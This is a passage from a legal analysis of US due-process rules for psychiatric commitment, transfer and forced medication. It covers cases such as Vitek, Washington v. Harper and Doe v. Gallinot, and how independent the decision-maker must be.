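Justice White wrote the Court's opinion, but only three other justices joined the part about lawyers. White acknowledged that the Court had not required states to appoint a lawyer automatically for poor prisoners in other kinds of hearing, but it had recognized that prisoners who cannot read or have little education need more help. He thought a prisoner who might be mentally ill probably needed help even more, because such a prisoner was less likely to understand his rights or be able to use them.

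Justice Powell, the fifth member of the majority, agreed that the prisoner must have help. The hearing would consist largely of expert testimony that most people cannot follow, and a prisoner has little access to anyone who could explain it. But Powell did not think the helper had to be a lawyer. The Court had held in *Parham* that a person without legal training could decide whether to admit a child to hospital. Powell reasoned that if the Constitution allows a non-lawyer to decide a medical question, it also allows a non-lawyer to assist the person affected. He thought a psychiatrist or other mental health professional would normally be preferable, but he did not rule out a lay person. Any helper had to be competent, independent, and free to act solely in the prisoner's best interest.

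Without Powell there was no majority for Jones, so the Court modified the judgment to fit his opinion. The right to a lawyer became a right to qualified and independent assistance.

Powell's inference from *Parham* is weaker than it looks, because deciding a case and helping someone argue it are different jobs. A psychiatrist is better able than most lawyers to see that a diagnosis rests on weak evidence, but a lawyer is better able to insist that the state disclose its evidence, to cross-examine, and to notice that a diagnosis does not establish the statute's other condition, that the prison cannot provide treatment. Which helper is more useful depends on what is in dispute, and Powell assumed that the dispute would usually be about the diagnosis.

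### The same premise with opposite conclusions

The majorities in *Parham* and *Vitek* both called the question before them "essentially medical", and both quoted a passage from *Addington v. Texas* (1979) saying that whether someone is mentally ill depends on the meaning of facts that psychiatrists and psychologists must interpret. The *Parham* majority used the passage to help show that a doctor could decide without a hearing. In *Vitek* the Court wrote that the medical nature of the question did not excuse the state from due process, and that the "subtleties and nuances" of psychiatric diagnosis were precisely what justified an adversary hearing.

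*Addington* does not settle which use is right, because the dispute there was over how certain a jury must be before it commits someone. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely, and a jury did so after a six-day trial in which he had a lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard under which a fact need only be more likely than not, was too low. It required "clear and convincing" evidence, but refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The reference to subtleties and nuances comes from the Court's explanation of that refusal. It reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet the criminal standard, and people who badly needed treatment would go without it. The Court therefore relied on this uncertainty to require less of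 the state in *Addington*, but more in *Vitek*.

The two conclusions may both be true if experts' judgements are uncertain, because a judge might do no better and somebody should still be able to challenge the expert. *Vitek* allows for both, since the prisoner can question the clinician's opinion and another professional can still make the decision. This leaves unexplained why a child should not have the same opportunity.

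Part of the explanation is who started the process. In Georgia a parent asked for the admission and a doctor checked the request, so two people in different positions had to agree. In Nebraska the clinician's finding started the process and was also the only check on it. The Supreme Court had worried in *Parham* that a hearing would harm the family, whereas Jones and the state were already opponents.

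Neither point helps much with J.R., a ward of the state who was no better able than Jones to contest what officials wrote about him. Under the two decisions, a convicted robber gets notice, a hearing, a helper and written reasons before he goes to a mental hospital, while a neglected child in state care gets an examination by a doctor. White does not address this difference in his *Vitek* opinion, where he cites *Parham* only on stigma.

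### Walter Harper and Policy 600.30

Ten years later the Court heard a case from a state that had tried to follow *Vitek*. Walter Harper had been in Washington's prison system since 1976, also for robbery. He took antipsychotic drugs voluntarily for several years, in prison and on parole. In December 1981 the state revoked his parole because he had assaulted two nurses, and he went to the Special Offender Center, a 144-bed institution for prisoners with serious mental disorders. About 27 of its inmates were being medicated involuntarily, according to the Washington Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Harper v. State*. In November 1982 Harper refused to keep taking the drugs, and his doctor asked to medicate him against his will.

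The Center had a procedure for such requests, Policy 600.30, which the state had written partly in response to *Vitek*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington et al. v. Harper* (1990) describes it. If a prisoner refused drugs that a psychiatrist had prescribed, the Center could override the refusal only if he had a mental disorder and, as a result, was either "gravely disabled" or likely to cause serious harm to himself, other people or their property. A person was gravely disabled if he was in danger because he could not meet his own basic needs, or if he was deteriorating severely and not getting essential care.

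A committee made up of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and the Center's Associate Superintendent decided whether the prisoner met these conditions. None of them could be involved in his treatment or diagnosis at the time of the hearing, though having treated him in the past did not disqualify them. Approving medication took two votes, including the psychiatrist's, so the psychiatrist could block it alone and the other two could block it together.

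The prisoner received at least 24 hours' notice of the hearing, and the staff could not medicate him before it. The notice had to give the tentative diagnosis, the facts behind it and the staff's reasons for thinking medication necessary. He could attend the hearing, present evidence and witnesses, and cross-examine staff. He had the help of a lay adviser who understood the psychiatric issues and had played no part in his case. He received a copy of the minutes and had 24 hours to appeal to the Center's Superintendent, who had 24 hours to decide. After that he could ask a state court to review the decision.

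If the committee approved the drugs, it had to review the case again after seven days. After that, the treating psychiatrist reviewed the case and reported to the prison system's medical director every 14 days. The state later added a new hearing after 180 days.

A nurse practitioner from another institution advised Harper at his first hearing. The committee found him dangerous to others, the Superintendent upheld the decision, and staff medicated him for about a year. He then spent a month at a different prison without medication, and his condition deteriorated. After his return, a committee approved the drugs again, and he received them until June 1986.

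Harper sued in 1985, arguing that only a court could make this decision. The Washington Supreme Court agreed, holding that the drugs were so intrusive that *Vitek*'s protections were not enough. The state would have to go before a judge and prove, by "clear, cogent, and convincing" evidence, that medication was necessary and effective for a compelling state interest. The judge would also have to consider what Harper wanted, or what he would have wanted if he were competent.

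### Why the majority left the decision to clinicians

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Kennedy. It first held that a state may force antipsychotic drugs on a seriously mentally ill prisoner who endangers himself or others, if the treatment serves his medical interests. The Court applied the test for prison rules that limit a constitutional right, which upholds a rule if it is reasonably related to a legitimate interest of the prison. That test is easier for the state to meet than the one Washington's court had used.

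Policy 600.30 did not require the committee to find that the drugs would benefit the prisoner. The majority inferred this safeguard from the requirement that a psychiatrist first prescribe the drugs, and it declined to assume that doctors would prescribe them for non-medical reasons. The protection therefore depends more on the treating doctor's professional ethics than on anything the committee must decide.

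The majority then weighed the *Mathews* factors. It recognized that Harper had a substantial interest in refusing the drugs, because forcing an injection on someone interferes with his liberty and the drugs alter the chemistry of the brain. Their side effects can be serious and occasionally fatal. The majority estimated that between 10% and 25% of patients develop tardive dyskinesia, a sometimes irreversible disorder that causes uncontrollable movements, especially of the face. It accepted the American Psychiatric Association's figure that about 10% of those cases are severe.

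The Court nevertheless concluded that clinicians would protect the prisoner's interests adequately, and perhaps better than a judge. One reason was that a patient's wishes may change, as Harper's had, and clinicians observe him continuously, while a judge sees him at one hearing. The committee also regularly reviewed the type and dose of the drugs and could order changes.

The majority's other reasons came largely from *Parham*. The committee had to decide whether the prisoner had a mental disorder and whether it made him dangerous, and the majority considered both medical questions. It thought medical professionals were also the best judges of the drugs' risks, and that court hearings would take money and staff time from treatment. It doubted that an outsider would make much difference, citing studies in which outside reviewers nearly always agreed with the treating doctor.

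The point about continuous observation is a good argument for having clinicians monitor treatment once it has begun, but a weaker one for having them make the first decision. The three committee members were not allowed to be treating Harper at the time of the hearing, so they too had to rely largely on what his doctors reported. Dangerousness is also only partly a medical question, since psychiatric training does not settle how likely an assault must be before the state may force drugs on someone. Kennedy conceded that the decision had "societal and legal implications", but held that the Constitution still allowed medical personnel to make it under fair procedures.

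The majority considered the committee independent enough, since none of its members was currently treating or diagnosing Harper. It found no evidence that institutional bias had affected his case and would not presume any. It also did not object to the committee meeting with staff before the hearing without Harper, because there was no evidence that the committee had become biased or decided the case in advance. Justice Stevens, dissenting with Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought the committee's structure made it biased.

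Justice Blackmun, who joined the majority, noted that the American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association had urged opposite results in the case. He thought much of the difficulty would disappear if states formally committed mentally ill prisoners, and he advised them not to neglect that step when a prisoner showed significant signs of incompetence.

### The standard of proof and the lay adviser

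The majority dismissed the demand for clear, cogent and convincing evidence in two sentences, calling that standard "neither required nor helpful" when medical personnel make the decision. This is hard to reconcile with *Addington*, where the Court required a very similar standard before a state could commit an adult indefinitely. The Court explained there that a standard of proof sets how confident the decision-maker must be, and so determines which side bears more of the risk of a mistake. A panel of clinicians also has to decide how confident to be. If two of its members think a prisoner is slightly more likely than not to be dangerous, they cannot work out from their training whether that is enough.

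One possible defence is that doctors already have their own standard, so a legal formula might add little to what they would do anyway. The Court had noted in *Addington* that doctors work with "reasonable medical certainty" and that psychiatrists have difficulty with legal categories such as reasonable doubt. But the majority in *Harper* did not make this argument, and it would not explain why the profession's standard should also set the balance between a prisoner's liberty and the prison's safety.

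Harper had also objected that the policy did not let a lawyer represent him. The majority adopted the view that Powell alone had held in *Vitek*. It saw no clear reason why finding errors in medical judgement should require a lawyer, and cited Powell's opinion in holding that an independent lay adviser who understood the psychiatric issues was sufficient. Powell had said that a mental health professional would normally be preferable, but that lay people could possibly serve in some cases.

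Prison systems still use committees of this kind. Washington's current procedure is a later version of the one Harper challenged. The Washington Department of Corrections' *Involuntary Antipsychotic Administration* (2022) requires a report to the committee at least 24 hours before the hearing, and the report must describe any less intrusive treatments staff considered or tried. The Georgia Department of Corrections' *Involuntary Medication Administration* (2023) cites *Harper* and provides for a committee of three of the facility's own staff. The Alabama Department of Corrections' *Involuntary Psychotropic Medication* (2024) has an Involuntary Medication Review Committee consider every request.

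### The three cases compared

*Parham* and *Vitek* set minimum requirements, whereas in *Harper* the Court upheld one state's policy as sufficient. Kennedy wrote that due process requires "certain essential procedural protections" and that Policy 600.30 contained all of them, but he did not list them, so another state could not be sure which parts of the policy it could leave out. The *Harper* column below describes the policy as it stood at Harper's first hearing.

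| | *Parham* (1979) | *Vitek* (1980) | *Harper* (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Child whose parent or guardian asks for admission | Convicted prisoner | Convicted prisoner with a serious mental illness |
| Decision | Admission to a state mental hospital | Transfer from prison to a mental hospital | Antipsychotic drugs against the prisoner's will |
| Decider | Doctor, who may be on the hospital's staff | Independent decision-maker, who may work for the prison or hospital | Psychiatrist, psychologist and administrator, none currently treating the prisoner; the psychiatrist must be in the majority |
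| Hearing | None; the doctor investigates and interviews the child | Adversary hearing after written notice | Adversary hearing after at least 24 hours' notice |
| Assistance | None required | Qualified and independent helper, not necessarily a lawyer | Independent lay adviser who understands the psychiatric issues |
| Review | Periodic independent review; habeas corpus | No schedule set by the Court; state law required return to prison once treatment was unnecessary | Committee after 7 days, then psychiatrist's report every 14 days; appeal to the Superintendent; state court |

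## Where a court is still needed

*Parham*, *Vitek* and *Harper* concerned children and prisoners. A free adult has stronger protection against long-term commitment. The state must give notice, hold a hearing before a neutral tribunal (usually a judge or jury) and prove its case by clear and convincing evidence.

### Free adults and long commitments

State legislatures gave judges a role in civil commitment while the U.S. Supreme Court still required little. *Involuntary Civil Commitment*, Hannah-Alise Rogers's 2023 report for Congress, describes the case of Elizabeth Packard, who entered an Illinois state hospital in 1860 under a law that let husbands commit their wives without real evidence of mental illness. After her release, Packard campaigned for judicial procedures, and four states changed their laws. In *Simon v. Craft* (1901), a jury had found a widow of unsound mind in her absence,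 after her doctor decided that going to court would harm her health, and a guardian later sold her home. The Supreme Court accepted the jury proceeding because she had received notice and could have put up a defence.

The U.S. Supreme Court was much more demanding in *Specht v. Patterson* (1967). Colorado had convicted Specht of a sexual offence that carried at most ten years in prison. The trial judge instead sentenced him under a separate Sex Offenders Act, which allowed any term from one day to life if the judge believed the offender threatened bodily harm to the public, or was a habitual offender and mentally ill. Psychiatrists examined Specht and reported to the judge, but Specht had no hearing at which to answer them. The Court held that he was entitled to a hearing he could attend with a lawyer, where he could cross-examine the witnesses against him and offer his own evidence, and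 to findings detailed enough for a meaningful appeal.

A judge had made the decision in Specht's case, so the ruling establishes a right to a hearing more clearly than a right to a judge. Five years later, in *Lessard v. Schmidt*, a federal district court applied similar protections to ordinary civil commitment. These protections included a lawyer, a preliminary hearing within 48 hours of detention, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the law review article *The Supreme Court Examines Civil Commitment Issues*.

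The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that last requirement in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Texas had already committed Frank Addington for short periods seven times and indefinitely three times. He admitted that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was dangerous. His lawyer told the Court at oral argument that he had spent almost three years in a locked hospital. Texas had given him a jury trial, so the Court had no reason to consider whether some other body could have committed him, but it said that states could vary their procedures as long as they met the constitutional minimum.

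The Supreme Court has therefore never squarely held that only a court may commit a free adult. It came closest in *Specht*, where it quoted with approval an appeals court's demand for "a full judicial hearing". But it classed Specht's sentence as criminal punishment, which courts impose anyway. Rogers lists other questions the Court has left open, including whether a poor person facing commitment has a right to a lawyer, an independent expert or a jury. Many states provide these by statute, and the judge's role also rests mainly on statute. Congress also went beyond what the Constitution requires. After *Vitek* allowed someone inside the institution to decide, Congress gave federal prisoners a court hearing before a transfer to a mental hospital, because a Senate committee thought an administrative process was not enough.

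Some states have used boards to order commitments. In *Doremus v. Farrell* (1975), a board committed a man named Rosenfield for up to 60 days. He had no notice of the hearing, no lawyer and no chance to attend. The board heard no testimony and relied on the written accusation and a report by the examining doctor, who was one of its own members. Rosenfield lacked nearly all the protections that Specht had won. A board could provide all of them without becoming a court if it excluded the examining doctor and held a proper hearing.

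These protections also depend on the state treating the patient as involuntary. The State of Minnesota's *Civil Commitment* describes Darrell Burch, who was hallucinating when he signed voluntary admission papers at a hospital he believed was heaven. He stayed for five months without a hearing. In *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed him to sue.

### Emergency holds

A person in crisis may come to harm before a hearing can be arranged, so states let a police officer or clinician start a short confinement that someone else must review later. The leading case on how soon that review must happen is *Doe v. Gallinot* (1981), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

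In February 1975 a police officer, Gary Gallinot, saw a man acting apprehensively in a hospital car park and had him taken to a mental health facility. A psychiatric nurse decided that the man, who later sued as John Doe, was "gravely disabled", meaning that a mental disorder left him unable to provide his own food, clothing or shelter. Her certificate was enough to hold him for 72 hours. A state hospital gave him large doses of sedatives and psychotropic drugs, and a staff physician then certified him for another 14 days. Doe asked for judicial review by habeas corpus and won his release 14 days after his detention began.

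California argued that this remedy was enough protection, since any patient who asked to leave could have a court hearing within two judicial days, with a free lawyer if necessary. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because many patients were too drugged, distressed or confused to ask. A substantial number of those who did ask were released at or before the hearing, which suggested that some of the patients who did not ask should not have been held either. The court added that the more accurate the hearings were, the less sense it made to limit them to patients able to ask. Justice Brennan had made much the same objection to Pennsylvania's procedure for children, but the Supreme Court majority had not accepted it.

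Under the timetable set in Doe's case, a person could be held for emergency treatment for the first 72 hours without a hearing. After that, by the seventh day of confinement, the state itself had to arrange a neutral review of whether there was probable cause to hold the person. The reviewer did not have to be a judge and, under *Parham* and *Vitek*, could often come from inside the institution.

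The hospitals had warned that doctors would spend their time testifying instead of treating patients. The Ninth Circuit called this speculative, because nobody had yet decided what form the hearing would take. But Berger reports that in January 1982 the district court required all the procedural protections of a habeas corpus hearing, so the hospitals' fear was better founded than the appeals court had acknowledged. The district court was flexible about who could preside, accepting a medical doctor, a judicial officer, an administrative law judge, a court-appointed commissioner or referee, or a clinical social worker with ten years' experience in mental health. Berger wonders why clinical psychologists were left out.

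California has since added to the list of people who may serve as hearing officers, which now includes nurses, family therapists, lawyers and even certified law students under section 5256.1 of the California Welfare and Institutions Code. Psychologists, nurses, social workers, therapists and counsellors need five years' experience in mental health. The San Mateo County Superior Court's *Standing Order 17-144* (2017) requires hearing officers to come from a list approved unanimously by a panel that includes the local mental health director. San Mateo County's *5270 Certification Review Hearings* (2025) extended these reviews to a further 30-day hold.

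Even in the 1970s, longer confinement involved a court. In *Doe v. Gallinot* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted that California's conservatorships, which could last a year, had some provision for judicial review. However, the person had no part in the proceeding for a temporary conservatorship.

### Forced medication in New Jersey and Massachusetts

Once a court has committed someone, the hospital may want to give drugs that the patient refuses. The Supreme Court has never decided whether civilly committed patients have a constitutional right to refuse them. Separate lines of cases that began in the 1970s led New Jersey to leave the decision to hospital staff and Massachusetts to give it to judges.

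John Rennie was on his twelfth stay at a New Jersey state hospital when he sued. If he refused medication, the state's rules required his doctor to explain the drugs to him and then discuss his refusal with the treatment team. If he still refused, the hospital's medical director examined him and could approve the medication. The district court thought that a director under institutional pressure could not be independent enough, and ordered the state to bring in outside psychiatrists.

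In *Rennie v. Klein* (1981), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, agreed that patients had a qualified right to refuse medication but restored the state's procedure. It reasoned that staff who had watched a patient for weeks would judge better than a visiting psychiatrist, and that an adversary hearing could add to the patient's tensions. It also argued that if a doctor's informal investigation was enough to confine a child under *Parham*, it must be enough to medicate someone already confined. This last argument is weak because the doctor in *Parham* was checking a parent's request, while New Jersey's medical director was reviewing a decision by the hospital's own staff. A court had committed Rennie, but it had not ruled on whether he could be medicated against his will.

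In 1982 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Youngberg v. Romeo*, a case about a man with an intellectual disability in a Pennsylvania institution. The Court had just held in that case that courts should accept a professional's decision unless it departs substantially from accepted professional judgement. The Third Circuit approved the same procedure again in *Rennie v. Klein* (1983), though no single opinion won a majority. Judge Adams, who agreed with the result, pointed out that committed patients cannot seek a second opinion or reject the treatment, so he thought a state doctor must at least consider the side effects, consult other professionals and look into alternatives.

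A court-approved settlement kept New Jersey's procedure in place from 1984 until 2012. For the last 22 of those years, prisoners got a panel hearing under *Harper* while New Jersey's hospital patients got none, although the Third Circuit had said in 1981 that patients deserved at least as much protection as prisoners. An advocacy group sued in 2010, calling the procedure a "rubber stamp". According to *Disability Rights New Jersey, Inc. v. Velez*, the state eventually conceded that *Harper* had undermined the procedure. The state replaced it with a panel of a psychiatrist, an administrator and another clinician, none of them currently treating the patient. The panel holds a hearing within five days of receiving the doctor's report, and the patient can appeal to the medical director and then to a state court.

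The advocacy group still wanted a judge to decide before any medication began. The Third Circuit upheld the panel for most patients in *Disability Rights New Jersey v. Commissioner, New Jersey Department of Human Services* (2015). It made an exception for patients who were only waiting for somewhere else to live after a court had found that they did not need commitment.

In *Rogers v. Okin* (1980), a Massachusetts case, another federal appeals court instead required a formal finding, apparently by a judge, that a patient was incompetent before a hospital could forcibly medicate them outside an emergency. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but sent it back without resolving the constitutional question, because Massachusetts's highest court had meanwhile decided *Guardianship of Roe* under state law. In *Roe*, a probate judge had ruled that a guardian could consent to antipsychotic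 drugs for his ward, but the state's highest court held that the decision belonged to a judge.

In *Rogers v. Commissioner of the Department of Mental Health* (1983), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court extended this protection to committed patients, who remain competent to make their own treatment decisions until a judge finds otherwise. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, a court must still make that finding and then decide whether the person would choose the drugs if competent, which lawyers call substituted judgment.

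The two states disagree more about what has to be decided than about doctors' skill. New Jersey's staff decide whether a patient is dangerous without the drugs and whether the treatment is sound. A Massachusetts judge tries to work out what the patient would want, from evidence that includes the patient's past statements and beliefs as well as medical opinion. Psychiatrists have no special training in inferring someone else's values. The appeals court in *Rogers v. Okin* had proposed that doctors outside the treatment team check whether their colleagues were choosing as the patient would have chosen, which Berger calls "a rather strange use of expert decisionmaking". But the Massachusetts approach takes longer, and a patient may go without treatment during the delay.

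In New Jersey, a judge orders the confinement and a hospital panel approves the drugs, but some California practice is the reverse. Humboldt County's *Sempervirens Hearings Info Flyer* describes a hospital where a judge decides on forced medication and an informal hearing reviews the 14-day and 30-day holds. The nature of these decisions therefore doesn't determine whether doctors or judges make them.

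### A court afterwards

Habeas corpus lets a clinician detain a patient before a court reviews the case, but leaves the final decision to the court, which can order release. The court reviews the detention only if someone asks it to, so the Ninth Circuit would not accept habeas corpus as the only check on a 14-day hold.

Asking does not always work either. Hannah-Alise Rogers recounts *Clark v. Cohen* (1986), in which a woman had protested against her confinement for more than 28 years without a hearing before anyone with authority to settle her dispute with the institution. Her health providers had recommended that she move to a community home. The Third Circuit held that the state had violated due process and that she was entitled to periodic review.

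In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the Supreme Court considered how far officials can control detention without a court. Immigration authorities had ordered Kestutis Zadvydas deported after a series of crimes, but no country would take him, and the government claimed it could hold him indefinitely. Its officials reviewed such detentions themselves and required the detainee to prove that he was not dangerous. The Court avoided a constitutional ruling by reading the statute to allow detention only as long as deportation reasonably required, and it presumed six months to be reasonable. After that, a detainee could ask a habeas court for release by showing that deportation was unlikely in the reasonably foreseeable future.

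The Court also suggested that the Constitution might well forbid giving an administrative body "unreviewable authority to make determinations implicating fundamental rights". That would still allow officials to make the initial decision to detain someone, as long as a court can review it.

European human rights law is more explicit. Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone in detention to have a court decide speedily whether the detention is lawful and order release if it is not. In *X v. United Kingdom* (1981), the Home Secretary, a government minister, had recalled X, a conditionally released patient, to Broadmoor, a high-security hospital in England. X applied for habeas corpus, but the English court mainly examined whether the minister had acted within his legal powers, and did not fully examine whether X was still ill enough to need confinement. A mental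 health tribunal could consider that question, but for patients like X it could only advise the minister.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted habeas corpus as a check on the emergency recall but not on the continuing detention. It held that a specialized tribunal could review the detention instead of a traditional court if it was independent, followed a judicial procedure and could order release. Parliament gave the tribunals that power in 1982. Under the Court's rule, a psychiatrist may sit on the reviewing body, but a panel that only makes recommendations does not satisfy Article 5(4).

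English law had long let doctors act first. Kittrie's *Compulsory Mental Treatment and the Requirements of "Due Process"* describes a British bill under which a patient could be detained on two doctors' certificates without a court hearing, and a tribunal would review the case only if the patient demanded it. Most detentions in England and Wales still begin without a judge. An approved mental health professional, often a social worker, normally applies for the detention on the recommendation of two doctors. The Mental Health Act 2025 keeps that arrangement. Once the relevant provisions are in force, however, it will cut the first period of detention for treatment from six months to three and make tribunal reviews happen earlier.

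### What separates the cases

A person's status before the decision explains part of the pattern. A free adult has the most liberty to lose, and someone a court has already confined has less. New Jersey's exception fits this explanation, because a court had found that those patients no longer needed commitment. But status does not explain why J.R. received fewer procedural protections than Larry Jones.

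The length of confinement affects when a case must be reviewed more than who must review it. A nurse could hold Doe for three days, but someone neutral had to review the case by the seventh day. That reviewer could be a doctor, and courts have not set a number of days after which the Constitution requires a judge.

The choice of decision-maker depends mostly on the kind of question being decided, as the split over medication shows. Clinicians are better placed to predict how a patient will respond to a drug, but they have little advantage in determining what the patient would have wanted. But most cases involve both kinds of question, and a legislature can change the balance between them by rewriting the standard.

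In *Parham*, the Supreme Court gave heavy weight to the harm a hearing itself could do. The Third Circuit applied the same argument to Rennie, but it was weaker in his case because he was already in open conflict with his doctors. New Jersey later decided to hold hearings for patients like him, which also suggests that a hospital can tolerate them.

Later access to a court differs from the other considerations because better doctors or a longer hearing cannot simply make up for its absence. *Zadvydas* suggests that the U.S. Constitution requires this access, and Article 5(4) requires it in Europe. The person confined must also be able to use it. If a patient is too heavily sedated to ask for a lawyer, the state may have to start the review itself.

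## How independent of the confining party the decision-maker must be

In *Parham* and *Vitek*, the U.S. Supreme Court required a neutral or independent decision-maker but let that person work for the hospital or prison that would hold the patient. So independence does not require a different employer. The Court has never listed what it does require, and most of the relevant cases concern village mayors, optometrists, welfare offices and prison discipline rather than mental illness.

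### Neutrality, independence and passivity

Berger distinguishes neutrality, independence and passivity, which courts tend to treat as one quality. Decision-makers are not neutral if they stand to gain or lose something concrete from the result, or if they have a personal reason to favour or disfavour one of the parties. They are not independent if other people, such as an employer, a politician or the press, can influence the result. They are passive if they leave the parties to gather the evidence.

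A hospital psychiatrist who has no feelings about a patient is neutral, but she is not independent if the superintendent will punish her for discharging him. A retired doctor may be independent and still hold a grudge against the patient, so he would not be neutral. The admitting doctor in *Parham* could be neutral and independent, but was not passive, because the doctor had to interview the child and make inquiries.

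Berger thinks a psychiatrist can be neutral even when she relies on her own interview with the patient. Her position differs from that of a judge who happened to see a car crash, who may not try the resulting case because nobody can test their own memory impartially. The judge saw the crash by chance and has no special skill in observing crashes, whereas the psychiatrist is trained to examine patients and does so as part of the decision. A mistake in her examination would not mean she had taken sides. This is a good reason to let doctors decide, though it does not help a patient who disputes what the doctor saw.

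How independent the decision-maker must be also depends on the decision. Berger argues that a hospital usually has little at stake in whether it admits a stranger, unless it wants to fill beds. It has more at stake in whether a patient already on the ward takes medication, because this affects the staff's safety and working conditions. Once it has taken a position, it also has a reason to defend it. The same doctor could be independent enough to decide on an admission but not on forced medication a month later.

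### Money

The rule against a financial stake is the strictest part of the requirement. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people accused of breaking the Prohibition laws. He was paid for this work only if he convicted, and received $12 in Tumey's case. A unanimous Supreme Court held that this violated due process because the arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position. Tumey did not have to prove that the mayor had convicted him for the money.

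The mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) kept none of the fines he imposed, but they supplied a large share of the village budget he was responsible for. The Court held that he could not be the judge either. *Ward* is the closer comparison for a hospital, where an administrator on a fixed salary may still run a budget that depends on the number of patients. The Court also held that a possible new trial before another judge did not solve the problem, because the defendant was entitled to a neutral judge from the start. *Ward* was about a trial, but by the same reasoning, the chance to go to court later would not justify letting a doctor who earns a fee for each admission decide whether to commit a patient.

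In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a finding that a financial interest disqualified members of Alabama's optometry board from deciding whether optometrists who worked for a company should lose their licences. The board members were in private practice and could expect to gain customers if the company's optometrists had to stop practising. The same problem can arise whenever the experts on a panel come from the industry they are judging.

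In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court cited all three cases as examples of when the probability of actual bias is too high to tolerate. It added cases in which a party to the case had personally abused or criticized the decision-maker. That category could matter in a mental hospital, where a patient may have insulted or attacked the staff. It suggests that a nurse whom a patient has assaulted should not sit on the panel that decides whether to medicate him.

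### Reviewing one's own decision

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed a welfare official with some earlier involvement in a case to preside over the hearing, but not an official who had taken part in the decision under review. It applied a similar rule to parole in *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972). After a parolee's arrest, someone not directly involved in the case, who could be another parole officer, had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to revoke parole. An institution can therefore easily satisfy the rule by sending the case to a different member of staff.

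Berger gives two reasons for the rule. First, people who have announced a decision become "psychologically wedded" to it and want others to see that they were right. He suspects that doctors may feel this more strongly than most because they are sensitive about their professional reputations. Second, officials usually make the original decision by a less careful procedure than a hearing. If the same official presides at the hearing, he or she is already committed to the result of that procedure.

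Berger's second reason leads him to treat two kinds of doctor differently. If a psychiatrist fully examines a child and then advises the parents to seek admission, Berger would count that examination as the inquiry *Parham* requires, as long as the psychiatrist is sufficiently independent of the parents, because *Parham* does not require a second opinion. But in a full adversary hearing of the kind that followed *Doe v. Gallinot*, the doctor who first decided to detain the patient could not preside, because the hearing is meant to test that doctor's decision.

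The Court applied the principle to a judge in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*. As district attorney, Ronald Castille had approved seeking the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Castille later became chief justice of Pennsylvania, refused to step aside when Williams's case reached his court, and took part in the ruling against him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Castille should not have sat because the likelihood of bias, viewed objectively, was too high.

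The U.S. Supreme Court (2016) also found it irrelevant whether Castille's vote had changed the result, because an interested judge whose vote was unnecessary may still have persuaded the others. The same reasoning seems to apply equally to a three-person hospital committee, which may discuss a case less formally than a court does. However, *Williams* concerned a court, and the justices did not say whether administrative panels must follow the same rule.

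### Investigating and then judging

Many government agencies investigate a case, bring charges and then decide whether the charges are true. Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions, challenged this arrangement in *Withrow*. Wisconsin's medical examining board had investigated him at a closed hearing, which his lawyer attended. It then scheduled another hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence temporarily. A federal district court stopped that hearing because it thought the board could not judge charges that came from its own investigation.

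The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that anyone who objects to such a combination must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity in those serving as adjudicators" and show that, given what is known about human psychology, the combination creates too great a risk of bias or prejudgement.

The Court mainly argued that judges do something similar. A judge may find enough evidence to issue an arrest warrant and later preside over the trial. In an earlier case about the cement industry, members of the Federal Trade Commission had investigated a pricing system, and the Court had assumed that they all thought it illegal. The Court still let them hear the case, because the companies could present their own evidence and challenge the Commission's. The Court was also reluctant to disrupt many agencies. Congress had generally barred federal employees who investigate or prosecute a case from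 helping to decide it, but had exempted agency heads.

The comparison with judges is imperfect, because a judge who issues a warrant rules on evidence that the police bring and does not choose whom to investigate. The difference may have been smaller in Wisconsin, where an employee apparently gathered the evidence and a state lawyer presented it to the board, but the Court said its decision did not depend on this. Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, call the decision "embarrassingly poorly reasoned". They argue that agencies now routinely depart from neutrality in ways that would be unconstitutional in a court. Separating investigating from deciding may not be very hard. After the district court ruled against it, the Wisconsin board began assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others away from it.

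The Court distinguished *Goldberg* and *Morrissey* because the law in those cases required someone to review an earlier decision. Larkin's board had found probable cause, but whether to suspend him was a separate question that it would answer on fuller evidence, so it was not reviewing an earlier decision.

This distinction is hard to apply to a hospital. If a doctor detains a patient for three days and then decides whether to keep her for two more weeks, the hospital can call the second decision the next stage of the same process and rely on *Withrow*, while the patient can call it a review of the original detention and rely on *Morrissey*. The patient's description is better where the law provides the hearing as a check on the detaining doctor, as it did in *Vitek*, where the district court would not let the examining doctor vote.

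A challenger can overcome the presumption with evidence about the particular case. The Court cited several lower-court decisions that found a violation, but did not say whether it agreed with them. In one, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission had earlier worked, as an employee, on the same investigation. In another, a federal trade commissioner had given a speech showing he had already partly made up his mind.

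The Court also discussed *In re Murchison* (1955), in which a judge questioned witnesses in secret, charged them with contempt and then convicted them himself. He had probably relied on his own impressions from the secret session, which the defence could not test by cross-examination. A similar problem arises when a panel member relies on a memory of the patient behaving badly on the ward without mentioning it at the hearing.

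### Superiors, colleagues and captors

The Supreme Court has never held that decision-makers are disqualified merely because they work for the confining party. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), it accepted prison officials as impartial enough to decide disciplinary cases that could lengthen a prisoner's stay. In *Cleavinger v. Saxner* (1985), it considered whether such officials were independent.

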